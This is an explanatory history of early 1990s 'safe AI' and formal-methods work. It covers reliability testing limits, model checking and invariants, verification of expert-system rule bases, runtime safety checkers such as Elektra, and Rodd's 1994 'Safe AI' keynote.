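# Early "safe AI" proposals of the 1990s and the formal-methods approach to AI safety

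## Safety engineering, expert systems and formal methods around 1990

The phrase "safe AI" entered print in the first half of the 1990s. The people who used it were mostly control engineers and builders of expert systems, who worried about whether they could put artificial intelligence into a machine or a clinic where a failure could kill. They considered an AI system safe, roughly, if its builders could show that its chance of causing harm was acceptably low. One way to show this was to state mathematically what the system must never do, and then prove that it never does it. The languages and techniques for doing this are called formal methods. They came from ordinary software engineering, and researchers have revived the idea of applying them to AI several times since, most recently in the "guaranteed safe AI" proposals of the 2020s.

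### What "safe" meant

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or do grave damage. They agreed much less on how such a system should behave. In *Critical System Properties*, a survey for NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory, Rushby (1993) found "a surprising diversity of opinion" on this question, some of which was about terminology.

A program is *correct* if it meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. A system is *reliable* if it seldom fails to deliver the service required of it, and *safe* if it does not cause accidents, meaning unplanned events that kill or injure people or damage property or the environment. A system can be correct and reliable and still cause accidents, because the requirements it meets may be wrong.

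A program can be correct and reliable but still unsafe if its specification is wrong. For example, the specification for a level crossing on a double-track railway might require the barriers to lower when a train passes the approach sensor and rise when that train has left the crossing. If two trains approach from opposite directions, a bug-free program will raise the barriers after the first has cleared the crossing, and a car could drive into the path of the second. Testing the program against the specification would not reveal this fault.

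Rushby cites Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of software safety, and the sociologist Charles Perrow for the claim that most accidents come from poor foresight and wrong or incomplete requirements. A later article, *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems*, gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an expensive example. Its engineers reused software that had always worked in its original environment and did not test it well enough in the new one.

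A system can also be safe but unreliable. Rushby borrows an example from Leveson, a program that compares readings in a nuclear plant with their limits, marks those outside the limits as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down on certain combinations. The obvious design starts with every reading unmarked, so if the program stalls halfway, a dangerous reading may go unnoticed. The safer design starts with every reading marked as tripped and clears each one only after checking it, so a stall causes a needless shutdown, which costs money but hurts nobody. This approach requires a safe state to fall back on, such as a reactor shutdown, which an aircraft in mid-flight does not have.

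Safety engineers focus on *hazards*, system states that can lead to harm under some conditions of the surroundings, because no designer controls everything that leads to an accident. For example, air traffic control cannot keep pilots alert, but it can try to keep aircraft apart, so the hazard is two aircraft closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The effort spent on a hazard should depend on its risk. *A Methodology for the Requirements Analysis of Critical Real-Time Systems* (de Lemos, 1994) divides risk into the chance of entering the hazardous state, the chance that an accident follows, and how bad the accident would be.

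Engineers had long looked for hazards in hardware by reasoning backwards from a dangerous state to its possible causes. Leveson applied the method to software. Her survey *Software safety* (1986) still described software safety as a relatively new research area. In one trial that Rushby recounts, she and a colleague spent two days working backwards through more than 1,250 lines of a spacecraft's control code and found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the craft. An independent group had already tested the program by conventional means and missed it. This is a single case, reported by the people who invented the method, but it shows why safety engineers did not trust a program just because it had passed its tests.

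### What "AI" meant

To an engineer in 1990, artificial intelligence mainly meant expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules and facts taken from human specialists. A typical rule might read "if the coolant pressure is falling and the pump is running normally, suspect a leak", and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, chained such rules together until it reached a diagnosis or a recommendation. The term also covered planners, which took a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that led from the start to the goal. Neural networks counted as artificial intelligence too, though they were tiny by present standards, with perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable numbers that a training procedure set from examples. These programs fitted badly into the engineer's scheme. A flight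 controller had a written specification, but often the rules of an expert system were the only description of what a good diagnosis was, and a new rule could upset conclusions that the old ones had reached without trouble.

### Why testing could not settle the matter

Even for conventional software, the most demanding users had set a reliability target that no test could confirm. Civil aviation's goal was no more than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to show that software met such a target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

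Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate, with a mean time μ between them. A tester runs n copies at once, replaces any that fail, and stops after r failures. The expected length of the test is

D = μ × r / n.

At one failure in 10⁹ hours, μ is 10⁹ hours. With one copy, and waiting for a single failure, D is also 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's table gives longer times because they allow a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure for a whole ten-hour mission, which makes μ ten times longer. They get 1,141,550 years for one copy, 114,155 for ten, and 114 for ten thousand, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure is also very weak evidence, since a system exactly at the limit has about a 37 percent (1/e) chance of running for the whole of μ without failing.

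Testers can also try to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating the fall in its failure rate as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 with one bug removed to under 0.0008 with six removed. On that trend, the program would meet the goal after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the measured range.

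Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the machine takes a majority vote. If each version errs once in a million executions, and the errors are independent, the vote goes wrong only about three times in 10¹² executions. In the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Testing also cannot directly measure joint failures at the low rates that matter. If two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

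The same demand for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ was the immediate trigger for similar work in London. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the problem for a general computing readership. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had submitted the paper in 1990. Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood's earlier conclusion about bug-removal curves that even if a program had achieved such a low failure probability, nobody could establish this in an acceptable time.

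The argument applies to fast controllers that take ten or more inputs a second, but less to advisory expert systems. These are closer to a program that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to answer, which would take only about 1.3 years to test to the same standard. However, Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also judge whether each answer was right, and with medical advice that judgement is the slow part. They also note that experiments cannot show that either proof or voting achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, so the choice between them has to rest on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

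### Proof, worked through on a water tank

Proof is attractive because it covers cases nobody has tried. *Are “Safe” Computer Systems Possible?* (Summerfield, 1994) gives the example of a tester who checks x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2 but has to stop somewhere, whereas a proof can cover every natural number at once. However, proof requires exact statements. Even a sentence that sounds clear, such as "The system will output the square root of the input", can leave undefined what should happen when the input is −4 or a word. Formal methods therefore begin by replacing such sentences with a mathematical language that has only one reading.

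One example is a water tank with levels numbered 0 to 4, where level 5 means that it has overflowed. Its inlet valve is either open or closed. In each step, say a minute, the water moves first. The level can stay the same or drop by one as people downstream draw water, and it can rise by one only if the valve is open. The controller then reads the new level and sets the valve to open at 3 or below and closed at 4 or above. The tank starts empty with the valve open. The specification is that the tank never overflows, meaning that level ≤ 4 in every state the system can reach.

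*Formal verification* means proving that this model satisfies this specification, and there are two main ways to go about it. *Model checking* is an automatic search through all the reachable states for one that breaks the property. Six levels and two valve positions make twelve conceivable states, but a search from the starting state meets only five of them:

| State now | Possible states after one step |
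|---|---|
| 0, open | 0 open; 1 open |
| 1, open | 0 open; 1 open; 2 open |
| 2, open | 1 open; 2 open; 3 open |
| 3, open | 2 open; 3 open; 4 closed |
| 4, closed | 3 open; 4 closed |

Every state in the right-hand column also appears in the left, so the search is complete, and it never reaches level 5. If the designer had set the controller to close the valve only at level 5, the search would have produced the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is far more useful to an engineer than knowing only that the design is wrong.

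*Theorem proving* derives the property by logical rules, with a person or a program checking each step. It usually relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves, so that it always holds. The condition "level ≤ 4" is too weak for this proof because it allows the state "4, open", which never arises but from which the tank may overflow one step later. The prover needs the stronger condition that the level is at most 4 *and that it is at most 3 whenever the valve is open*.

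At the start the level is 0 and the valve is open, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds before a step. If the valve is open, the level is at most 3 and can rise to at most 4. If the valve is closed, the level is at most 4 and cannot rise. Either way the new level is at most 4, and the controller leaves the valve open only if the new level is 3 or less. The condition therefore holds after the step, and by induction it always holds.

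Unlike the search, the proof took some ingenuity, because somebody had to find the stronger condition. But the same proof works for a tank of any height if N replaces 4 and N − 1 replaces 3. A model checker must search each height separately, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of tanks. Ten such tanks side by side have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, reachable combinations.

Both methods assume that the level never rises by more than one in a step. If a storm pushes in two levels' worth of water while the tank stands at 3 with the valve open, the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but its assumption has failed. De Lemos lists such simplifying assumptions as one of three limits of formal methods. A second is that people may misunderstand what users need, or write it down wrongly. If this tank supplies a reactor's cooling water, the dangerous state may be an empty tank,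 yet a controller that never opens the valve satisfies "never overflows". The third is that the verification can contain mistakes. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* reports that experience with checking proofs by machine suggests most theorems are right and most hand proofs of them are wrong. Summerfield adds that a full guarantee would also have to cover the processor, the operating system, the compiler and the proof checker. He expected correct systems within a few years, but thought truly safe ones were "as remote as the end of the rainbow".

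### Where industry used formal methods

Computer security had the most general specifications. Rushby describes formal models of secrecy, dating from the 1970s, in which a program may read only data classified at or below its own level and write only at or above that level. Safety had nothing comparable, because what counts as a hazard depends on the application. Among civilian users of formal methods, *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* singles out mainly the railways, which used the B-Method to prove that programs met their formal specifications. By 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence was among those advocating formal methods for critical software.

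Formal methods were still specialist work. Summerfield complained in 1994 that no commercial tools existed for the kind of fully rigorous specification he wanted. He noted that most projects that had tried formal methods reported considerably fewer errors, but they had also spent much more time and effort, which alone might explain the improvement. Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that formal specification and verification become tractable only when engineers design the system with them in mind.

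## Verifying expert systems, 1985 to 1993

Almost nobody built expert systems with proof in mind. Developers wrote some rules, tried them on cases, and added another rule whenever the program got a case wrong. In the late 1980s NASA was exploring the use of expert systems in airliner cockpits, where they might diagnose faults or advise the crew on fuel and thrust, and it funded a study of how people could come to trust them. In that study, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) reviewed the methods of ordinary software assurance and considered which would carry over to expert systems.

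### Why ordinary assurance did not fit

Most of those methods compare a program with its specification, and expert systems seldom had one. Users who do not know the correct answer cannot tell that the program has failed. A wrong diagnosis may look reasonable until an autopsy or an engine teardown reveals the error. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes on the resulting vicious circle, in which nobody required verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because it was not required.

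In place of a specification, developers usually compared an expert system with human experts, who were an unreliable standard. The developers of MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and had a panel of specialists rate them without knowing which was which. The panel judged MYCIN right in 65 percent of cases, while none of the nine people scored above 62.5 percent. The trial used only ten cases. Another program, R1, worked out how to assemble the parts of VAX computers. It went into routine use after its developers had tried it on fifty orders, the most recent ones each time, and a year later a human expert was still changing 40 to 50 percent of its configurations.

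O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, trace much of the difficulty to an expert system being both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge. Programmers can hope to remove the bugs from the software, but a model is never perfect, and even a program with no bugs will reproduce its expert's mistakes. Expert systems also often took on tasks that no program had done before, so developers started without a settled understanding of the task.

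Rule-based programs were also sensitive to the order in which their rules were applied. When several rules have their conditions met at once, the inference engine uses a *conflict-resolution strategy* to choose which one to apply, or "fire", next. Each rule can change the facts that later rules depend on, so a different choice can produce a different answer, and even irrelevant facts in the knowledge base can affect the choice. Rushby wanted testers to have a mode in which the engine would explore every successful path instead of stopping at the first, but no expert-system package of the time offered one.

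### Finding conflicts, gaps and loops

Without a specification, a checker can still look for signs that the rules disagree with each other. Take four rules for a cooling system:

- If the pressure is low, open the valve.
- If the temperature is high, close the valve.
- If the flow meter is reliable, the pump is working.
- If the pump is working, the flow meter is reliable.

Each rule looks sensible by itself. A table of the possible inputs to the two valve rules shows what is wrong with them together:

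| Pressure | Temperature | Instruction to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | open and close (conflict) |
| low | not high | open |
| not low | high | close |
| not low | not high | none (gap) |

An early checker for ONCOCIN, which advised doctors on chemotherapy, built tables of this kind and assumed that if a combination of conditions had no rule, somebody had probably forgotten to write one. But the tables grow fast, and twenty yes-or-no conditions already give more than a million rows.

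Rushby restates a shorter method, based on logic, from work by Bellman and Walter. To look for conflicts, the checker joins with "or" all the conditions under which a rule opens the valve, does the same for closing it, and tests whether both results can be true at once. In this example, both are true when the pressure is low and the temperature is high. To look for gaps, the checker joins the conditions of all the valve rules with "or" and tests whether the result is true in every case. Here it is false when both readings are normal.

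The other two rules form a loop. A checker finds it by following each conclusion to the rules that use it as a condition and reporting any path that returns to its starting point. A program reasoning backwards from the question "is the pump working?" would cycle between these two rules without using any data from the pump.

Many tools compared rules only in pairs. Lockheed's CHECK program, for example, reported a conflict when two rules had the same conditions and contradictory conclusions, so it would have missed the valve rules, whose conditions differ. Other contradictions emerge only at the end of a chain of several rules.

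One of Bellman and Walter's examples contains a gap that a human reader could easily miss. When a certain condition was false, the rules set a variable to "high" if a reading was above 20, to "medium" if it was above 6 and at most 20, and to "false" if it was below 6. No rule covered a reading of exactly 6. Rushby gave the combined conditions to EHDM, a verification program with a built-in theorem prover, which failed to prove that some case always applied. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", EHDM found the proof in a couple of seconds.

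Such tools find what O'Keefe and O'Leary call anomalies, which may or may not be errors. A conflict can be deliberate, for instance if the program is supposed to offer several diagnoses. Checking the rules' structure also can't show that the knowledge is complete. If nobody thought of blocked pipes, the table has no empty row to reveal the omission.

A set of rules can be logically consistent and still lead a program to contradictory conclusions. The rules "if p then q" and "if p and r then not q" are logically consistent because both are true whenever p is false, but a program that receives p and r as facts will assert both q and not q. Rushby complained that none of the methods he reviewed formally defined consistency or completeness. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* later defined four basic types of anomaly in first-order logic, so that users could tell exactly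 what a tool checked for.

The checkers found many problems, which their makers took as evidence that they worked. Rushby concluded instead that if such crude tools found so much, the rule bases probably contained deeper faults. He cites a comparison by Pearce of two programs for diagnosing a satellite's power system. Engineers had written the first program's 110 rules by hand. A checker found seven problems in them, and the program diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A computer had generated the second program's 75 rules from a model of the satellite's electrical system. This program triggered no warnings, diagnosed all 14 failures, and took half as long to develop. Fourteen simulated failures on one satellite are limited evidence, but the result supported Rushby's main recommendation that engineers abandon rule bases with no underlying causal model for critical uses.

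### Proving how badly a program can fail

It may be possible to specify a disastrous diagnosis even if nobody can specify a good one. At a workshop in August 1988, Rushby (1988) argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?"

His NASA report turns this question into a way of writing requirements. *Service requirements* cover input formats, speed and other matters that engineers can specify as they would for any program. The *desired competency* is how well the program should do its job, and can be as vague as "at the level of factory experts". The *minimum competency* is the worst performance allowed, which engineers should state exactly.

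For example, a program called AALPS planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan was hard to define, or to recognise on sight. But if the crew drops tanks by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced as the load moves and leaves. Another program can check a plan for this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage. A proof, if someone could find one, would guarantee the balance of every plan AALPS could produce.

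Classification is harder, because the rules may be the only account of what a correct classification is. Engineers can still write partial requirements. A program that sorts aircraft into friendly and hostile might have to label an aircraft hostile whenever its fire-control radar has locked on, regardless of other data. Engineers can also restrict the program's intermediate conclusions, for example by requiring that it never classify one radar track as both a ship and a plane.

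Rushby used a toy program for packing groceries, described by Winston, to show what a proof would look like. Its rules put large items into bags that are empty or already hold large items, and treat medium items the same way. Small items may go into any bag that is not full. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, or an equivalent mixture. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds. A bag may break at 30 pounds, so the safety requirement is that every bag weighs less. The example shop sells six products, and testing every sequence of up to 100 purchases would take about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ runs.

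The proof uses an invariant, as in the water tank. Every bag starts empty and therefore safe. The rule for large items applies to a bag with at most five of them, weighing at most 20 pounds, and brings it to at most 24. The rule for medium items applies to a bag with at most eleven, weighing at most 22 pounds, and also brings it to at most 24. But a bag with fourteen of the heaviest small items weighs 28 pounds and is far from full, so the rule for small items can add a fifteenth. The bag then weighs 30 pounds and may break. If the program went on to fill it, it would weigh 48 pounds. Rushby proposed stronger bags or an extra condition on the rule for small items.

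Attempting the proof revealed a fault, though in a program of only three rules. The result also relied on Rushby's interpretation of "a bag with large items" as a bag containing only large items, which the rule does not say.

### When the answer depends on the order of the rules

The grocery argument deals with each rule separately, so it holds in whatever order the rules fire. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) introduced a general notion of this kind, *approximate semantics*, in *Formal verification of AI software*. An exact mathematical account of a rule-based program has to include its conflict-resolution strategy, which can be complicated. The approximate account leaves the strategy unspecified, so anything engineers prove from it holds for every strategy.

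This approach works well for invariants, because engineers only need to check that the initial facts satisfy them and that no rule can break them. It also works for conditions that compare the facts before and after a step, such as "the program never deletes a recorded fault". It cannot generally establish which answer the program will give, because that may depend on the strategy.

Rushby and Whitehurst also identified two ways to write specifications for expert systems. In *constraint satisfaction*, the specification lists conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, as with the loading plans. In *model inversion*, which suits diagnosis, a model of a machine predicts the symptoms each fault would cause, and the program must work backwards from the symptoms to a fault that would cause them.

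In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990), Rushby and Crow then tried these proposals on a program that other people had written. It was a prototype for the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside a spacecraft. The backpack had two sets of control electronics, side A and side B, each with a normal and a backup mode. The program had to notice when one side failed, test the backup modes, and choose a side to continue with. It consisted of 104 rules in a language called CLIPS.

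Rushby and Crow drew a diagram of the correct procedure and set out to prove that the program followed it. The proof failed because of the order in which the rules could fire. When side A came under suspicion, the rules for testing its backup mode and the rule for declaring it sound became ready to fire at the same time, and the answer could be trusted only if the tests fired first. The CLIPS documentation did not specify which would. In the version they used, rules earlier in the file tended to fire first, and the programmers happened to have put the tests earlier.

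Rushby and Crow tried the other order on a simulated side A that was faulty in both modes. The program flagged side A as suspect, never tested its backup mode, and reported it sound.

An approximate semantics cannot handle this kind of program, because it omits by design the one thing that makes the program work. Rushby and Crow thought the proof would have been fairly straightforward if the programmers had recorded the current stage of the procedure explicitly in the facts.

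Rushby and Crow also looked for an automatic way to tell whether a set of rules gives the same final result in any order, a property called *confluence*. Suppose a program can replace A with B or with C, can replace B with D, and can replace C with D unless E is present. If it starts with A alone, both routes end at D. If E is also present, the route through B still reaches D, but the route through C stops at C. The standard test examines cases where two rules compete for the same facts. Here two rules compete for A, but neither involves E, so the test misses the problem. Rushby and Crow concluded that practical tests would probably require a language without "unless" conditions or rule priorities, and that programmers would probably not accept such a language.

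They did not consider the program AI "in any meaningful sense." It followed a fixed procedure, 73 of its 104 rules served as a lookup table, and they were able to write a version in BASIC. If rule order could defeat a proof about a program this simple, a program that searched for its answers would presumably be even harder to verify.

A more ambitious response was to specify the interpreter, the program that runs the rules. Craig (1991), in *The Role of Formal Specification in Rule-Based Real-Time AI*, described three completed specifications and the use of formal methods in developing AI interpreters, which he saw as a step towards reliable real-time AI. An exact definition of how the interpreter chooses its next rule would let engineers reason about cases like the backpack, but it would not show that the rules were good. *A formal approach to validation and verification for knowledge-based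 control systems*, a NASA outline, said that existing techniques did not seem appropriate for knowledge-based software and sketched an alternative.

### Elektra: rules as the safety check

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a safety module for Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking from ITT-Austria. An interlocking controls signals and points so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. In Elektra, a main channel works out the commands and a rule-based component called the "safety bag" checks them. The design called for roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions, written as rules in the AI language OPS83.

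A rule of this kind might forbid a green signal while the points on the route are unlocked, or while another train has permission to cross that route. If a programming error makes the main channel send a command to clear a signal across an occupied junction, the safety bag checks the command against its rules and the known state of the track. It finds a violation and blocks the command, so the signal stays red.

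Rules suit this job much better than they suit diagnosis. Railway engineers can say in advance which movements are dangerous, so the missing specification is less of a problem, and a railway usually has a safe state to fall back on. If each rule can only veto a command, and no rule can cancel another's veto, the order in which the rules fire does not affect the result. The safety bag will still let through a dangerous command that no rule forbids, and it depends on accurate information about the track.

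An accident would normally require both that the main channel issue a bad command and that the safety bag miss it. That makes accidents rarer, but it does not justify multiplying the two failure rates, since Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail together. For example, the designers could misunderstand the same signalling rule in both channels. But calculating a route and listing forbidden movements are quite different tasks, so they should produce fewer shared mistakes than writing the same program twice. ITT's prototype was still under construction when Nejdl and his colleagues published, so their paper describes a design but contains no operating record. Engineers later used the same arrangement in runtime monitors for learned controllers.

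### Can a proof say anything about a machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer objected to the whole idea of proving programs correct. He argued that a proof concerns a mathematical model, so it cannot guarantee what a physical machine running the program will do. A proof about the grocery rules, for example, would not cover a damaged memory chip, just as the water tank's proof did not cover a storm.

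This is hard to dispute as a point about logic, but how much it matters depends on what engineers want from a proof. Rushby gave one answer in the same year, in reply to an older attack by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. They had argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read, discuss and reuse it, which nobody would do with the long and tedious proof of a program. Rushby answered that people who work with a theorem prover spend most of their time finding counterexamples and correcting mistakes. He and his colleagues had just used one on a well-known algorithm for keeping computer clocks in step, and had found major flaws in the journal's published proof that mathematicians' ordinary checks had missed.

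He also recommended proof for the most critical requirements and conventional testing for the rest, a much weaker position than the one Fetzer attacked. A proof that finds a design error is useful whether or not the memory chip works. But this defence doesn't settle how much a successful proof should raise confidence in the machine itself. In 2009 Rushby returned to that question with Littlewood's idea that assessors could estimate the probability that a piece of software is perfect, after considering how its verification might have gone wrong.

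### Fox's case for a theory of decisions

Everyone in this debate took the expert's knowledge more or less as given and asked whether the program used it properly. Fox (1990) questioned that assumption in *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, asking in the subtitle whether the builders of expert systems should be "simulating experts or building formal theories". By then, a BBC television programme had discussed the risks of expert systems in 1989, and there had been calls to restrict unsupervised systems where safety was at stake.

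Fox pointed to decades of research showing that experts are biased and inconsistent, especially about probabilities, so a program that copies them will copy their weaknesses. Rushby's report describes a study in which researchers fitted simple formulas to the judgements of seven people who forecast the severity of hailstorms from radar images. On 75 storms, three of the forecasters did worse than the formulas that imitated them, and six of the seven formulas beat an expert system built for the same task. On a larger set of 453 storms, the expert system beat all seven formulas, but it barely beat another formula fitted to the actual outcomes of the original 75.

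The obvious formal alternative was classical decision theory, in which the program multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Fox thought that every builder of expert systems should learn this theory, but that it left out too much. It takes the decision and the options as given, whereas a program monitoring a patient must also recognise that a decision is needed, work out what kind it is, draw up the options, and revise the decision if new test results call for it. Good human experts do these things well, and Fox wanted researchers to find out how.

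He also wanted programs to be accountable. After an error, investigators must be able to find out why the program acted as it did, and a skilled supervisor must be able to overrule it where practical. The program therefore has to represent its options, data, assumptions and goals in a form that it and its supervisors can examine. He concluded that even a clever combination of logic and probability was not enough for fully autonomous decisions.

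Fox's formal theory would still borrow from experts, but it would try to capture what they do well and put it on a sound logical and statistical basis. The editorial lists what such a theory should cover but does not supply one. Fox later worked on the problem in medicine, in a 1993 paper and a project called RED.

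## The question whether safe AI is possible, 1994 to 2000

In December 1994 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) held a workshop in Hong Kong on the safety and reliability of controllers that used artificial intelligence. Michael Rodd wrote the first keynote paper, "Safe AI—is this possible?" The control engineers at the workshop were connecting AI directly to machinery, whereas many of the expert systems that had worried people in the 1980s only gave advice, which a doctor or an engineer could ignore.

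*Safety, Reliability and Applications of Emerging Intelligent Control Technologies* (Ng and Hung, 1995) collected the workshop's papers. In one, engineers adjusted a water-pressure controller with a genetic algorithm, which produces new settings from the best earlier ones. Others tuned a spacecraft's controller with a neural network, or steered a robot with fuzzy logic, in which a reading can count as partly high and partly normal. Such controllers were becoming more common, but engineers found it hard to predict how a plant containing one would behave in unexpected conditions.

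Rodd worked in Britain and had spent several years bringing control engineers and AI researchers together. *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control* (Rodd and Suski, 1989) contains the papers from a 1988 workshop in Swansea. The third workshop in the series was held in California in 1991, and its volume, Rodd and Suski's *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control 1991*, still included some "exotic" applications but was more practical. A symposium in Delft followed in 1992. One of its aims, according to Rodd and Verbruggen in *Artificial Intelligence in Real-Time Control 1992*, was for control engineers, AI specialists and the eventual users to meet.

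### The phrase "safe AI"

Rodd's keynote appeared in the workshop volume in May 1995 and in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* the same year. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy and M. S. Spellchecker cited it as evidence that people had used the phrase "safe AI" as early as 1995. The Hong Kong workshop took place in December 1994, so the phrase was in use by then, and Ruess and Burton (2022) also date the paper to 1994. They remark that the challenge of safe AI is not new, and their title, "Safe AI – How is this Possible?", differs from Rodd's by little more than a word.

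Other writers had come close to the phrase before him. Fox wrote about "safe expert systems" in 1990. DeCoste (1991), an AI researcher at Northwestern University, wrote about the "safe control" of physical systems, meaning detecting and avoiding dangerous situations while pursuing performance goals. In London, Malcolm's *Safety critical aspects of real-time expert systems* (1991) reported on a research programme that compared how different sectors, including AI and software engineering, approached safety-critical systems. Honderd (1993) edited *Intelligent systems*, the papers of a NATO workshop on the safety, reliability and maintainability of such systems. Three months before the Hong Kong workshop, Summerfield had asked nearly the same question as Rodd about computers in general.

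People who used the words "safe" and "AI" together did not always have the same concern. Zerkani and Baker (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence In Safety Engineering*, looked at how AI could help safety engineers do their jobs. DeCoste likewise wanted programs that would protect a plant. Rodd's title suggests a concern about the AI itself.

A first known use is therefore fairly weak evidence. It shows that the phrase made sense to an audience of control engineers by the end of 1994, but not that Rodd coined it, since somebody may have used it earlier in a talk, a memo or a paper that nobody has scanned. It is also little help in dating the worry, because Rushby was already asking in 1988 how badly an expert system could fail. And it doesn't make Rodd the founder of the research field that took the name "AI safety" from about 2010, which other people started with other dangers in mind.

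### Guaranteeing an answer in time

Rodd's title leaves his answer unclear, but the Hong Kong volume also contains a paper he wrote with A. V. Jones on what they thought was missing from the expert systems of the day. In *An Approach to the Design of Expert Systems for Hard Real-Time Control*, Jones and Rodd (1994) examined tools designed specifically for real-time use and concluded that they fell short both in reliability and in guaranteeing a response on time.

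Engineers call a control task *hard real-time* if a late answer is a failure. If a vessel will burst in two seconds, a correct instruction to open the relief valve is useless after three. A conventional controller usually does the same short calculation on every cycle, so engineers can work out the longest time it will take. An expert system may take a millisecond in one situation and a minute in another.

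It is hard to guarantee that a rule-based program will meet a deadline, partly because the inference engine has to find out which rules apply. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each could match any of the facts that the program currently holds. With 20 facts there are 20³, or 8,000, combinations. With 200 facts there are 8 million. Good engines usually avoid most of this work by remembering earlier matches, but an engineer who has to guarantee a deadline cares about the worst case. The number of facts is also likely to jump during an emergency, when alarms arrive from all over the plant and the answer is most urgent.

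A program may also have to withdraw its own conclusions. *2nd IFAC Workshop on Computer Software Structures Integrating AI/KBS Systems*, edited by Årzén (1994), collects the papers of another workshop that Rodd helped to plan, on AI in settings such as blast furnaces, sugar factories and wastewater plants. In one paper, the chemical engineer Venkat Venkatasubramanian gives the example of a tank with a blocked outlet. A diagnostic program concludes that the level in the tank cannot fall. If new data show that the tank has a large leak, the program must withdraw that conclusion and anything it inferred from it. How long this takes depends on how much the program has inferred from the mistaken conclusion.

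Jones and Rodd's remedy was a compiler that translated a set of rules into an ordinary procedure before the system went into use. The compiler could handle rules about time and about uncertain evidence, and the procedure it produced had a guaranteed worst-case running time. For example, if a procedure checks each of 100 loop-free rules at most once per cycle, and no check takes longer than 20 microseconds, the whole cycle takes at most 2 milliseconds, whatever the sensor readings. In return for this guarantee, developers had to give up some of the freedom that made expert systems attractive, such as the freedom to let rules create an unlimited number of new facts.

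Another advantage of a fixed procedure is that it settles the order of the rules in advance. The program for the astronaut's backpack worked only because its rules happened to fire in the right order. But a compiler will translate a bad rule as faithfully as a good one, so the plant may still get a wrong instruction, even if it arrives on time. Jones and Rodd also designed their runtime system so that engineers could add redundant software. This may help if one copy crashes, but copies that contain the same mistaken rule will all give the same wrong answer.

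### Neural networks and the missing specification

Neural networks have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A simple network of the kind engineers used in the 1990s multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this for one or two more layers. It does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so it can easily meet a deadline. It also has no rules that can contradict each other or fire in the wrong order.

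In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) found that engineers had no trusted techniques for using neural networks where safety was at stake. Their main complaint was the lack of any "rigid" way to specify a network, meaning one that nobody could misinterpret. Software engineers had formal methods, which were then fashionable in research, and informal ones, which industry had used for years, but neither had a counterpart for networks.

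Morgan and Austin gave two reasons to doubt that proving a network met its specification, if somebody could write one, would be easier than doing the same for an ordinary program. They admitted that the idea was tempting, because a network is simpler than most software and statisticians already had suitable methods for studying one.

The first problem was that engineers could not divide a network into useful parts. An engineer who has to check a large braking program can split it into a part that calculates speed from the wheel sensors, a part that detects skidding, and a part that sets the brake pressure. Each part has its own specification, so a colleague can check it without understanding the others. A network with 20 inputs, 50 units in the middle and 5 outputs has 1,250 weights, and training adjusts all of them together. An engineer usually cannot isolate a group of weights that detects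 skidding. The network may be one component of a larger system, but engineers could find little inside it to check separately.

Their other doubt arose because people tend to use networks for problems they cannot describe exactly, such as recognising a face or identifying a failing bearing from its sound. If an engineer could fully describe the sound of a failing bearing, a conventional program would often be enough. Training examples stand in for the specification, but a thousand recordings give the right answer for only those thousand sounds, and nobody has specified what the network should do with others. Morgan and Austin thought that existing verification methods would probably not work for such problems, and that more thorough testing might have to replace them.

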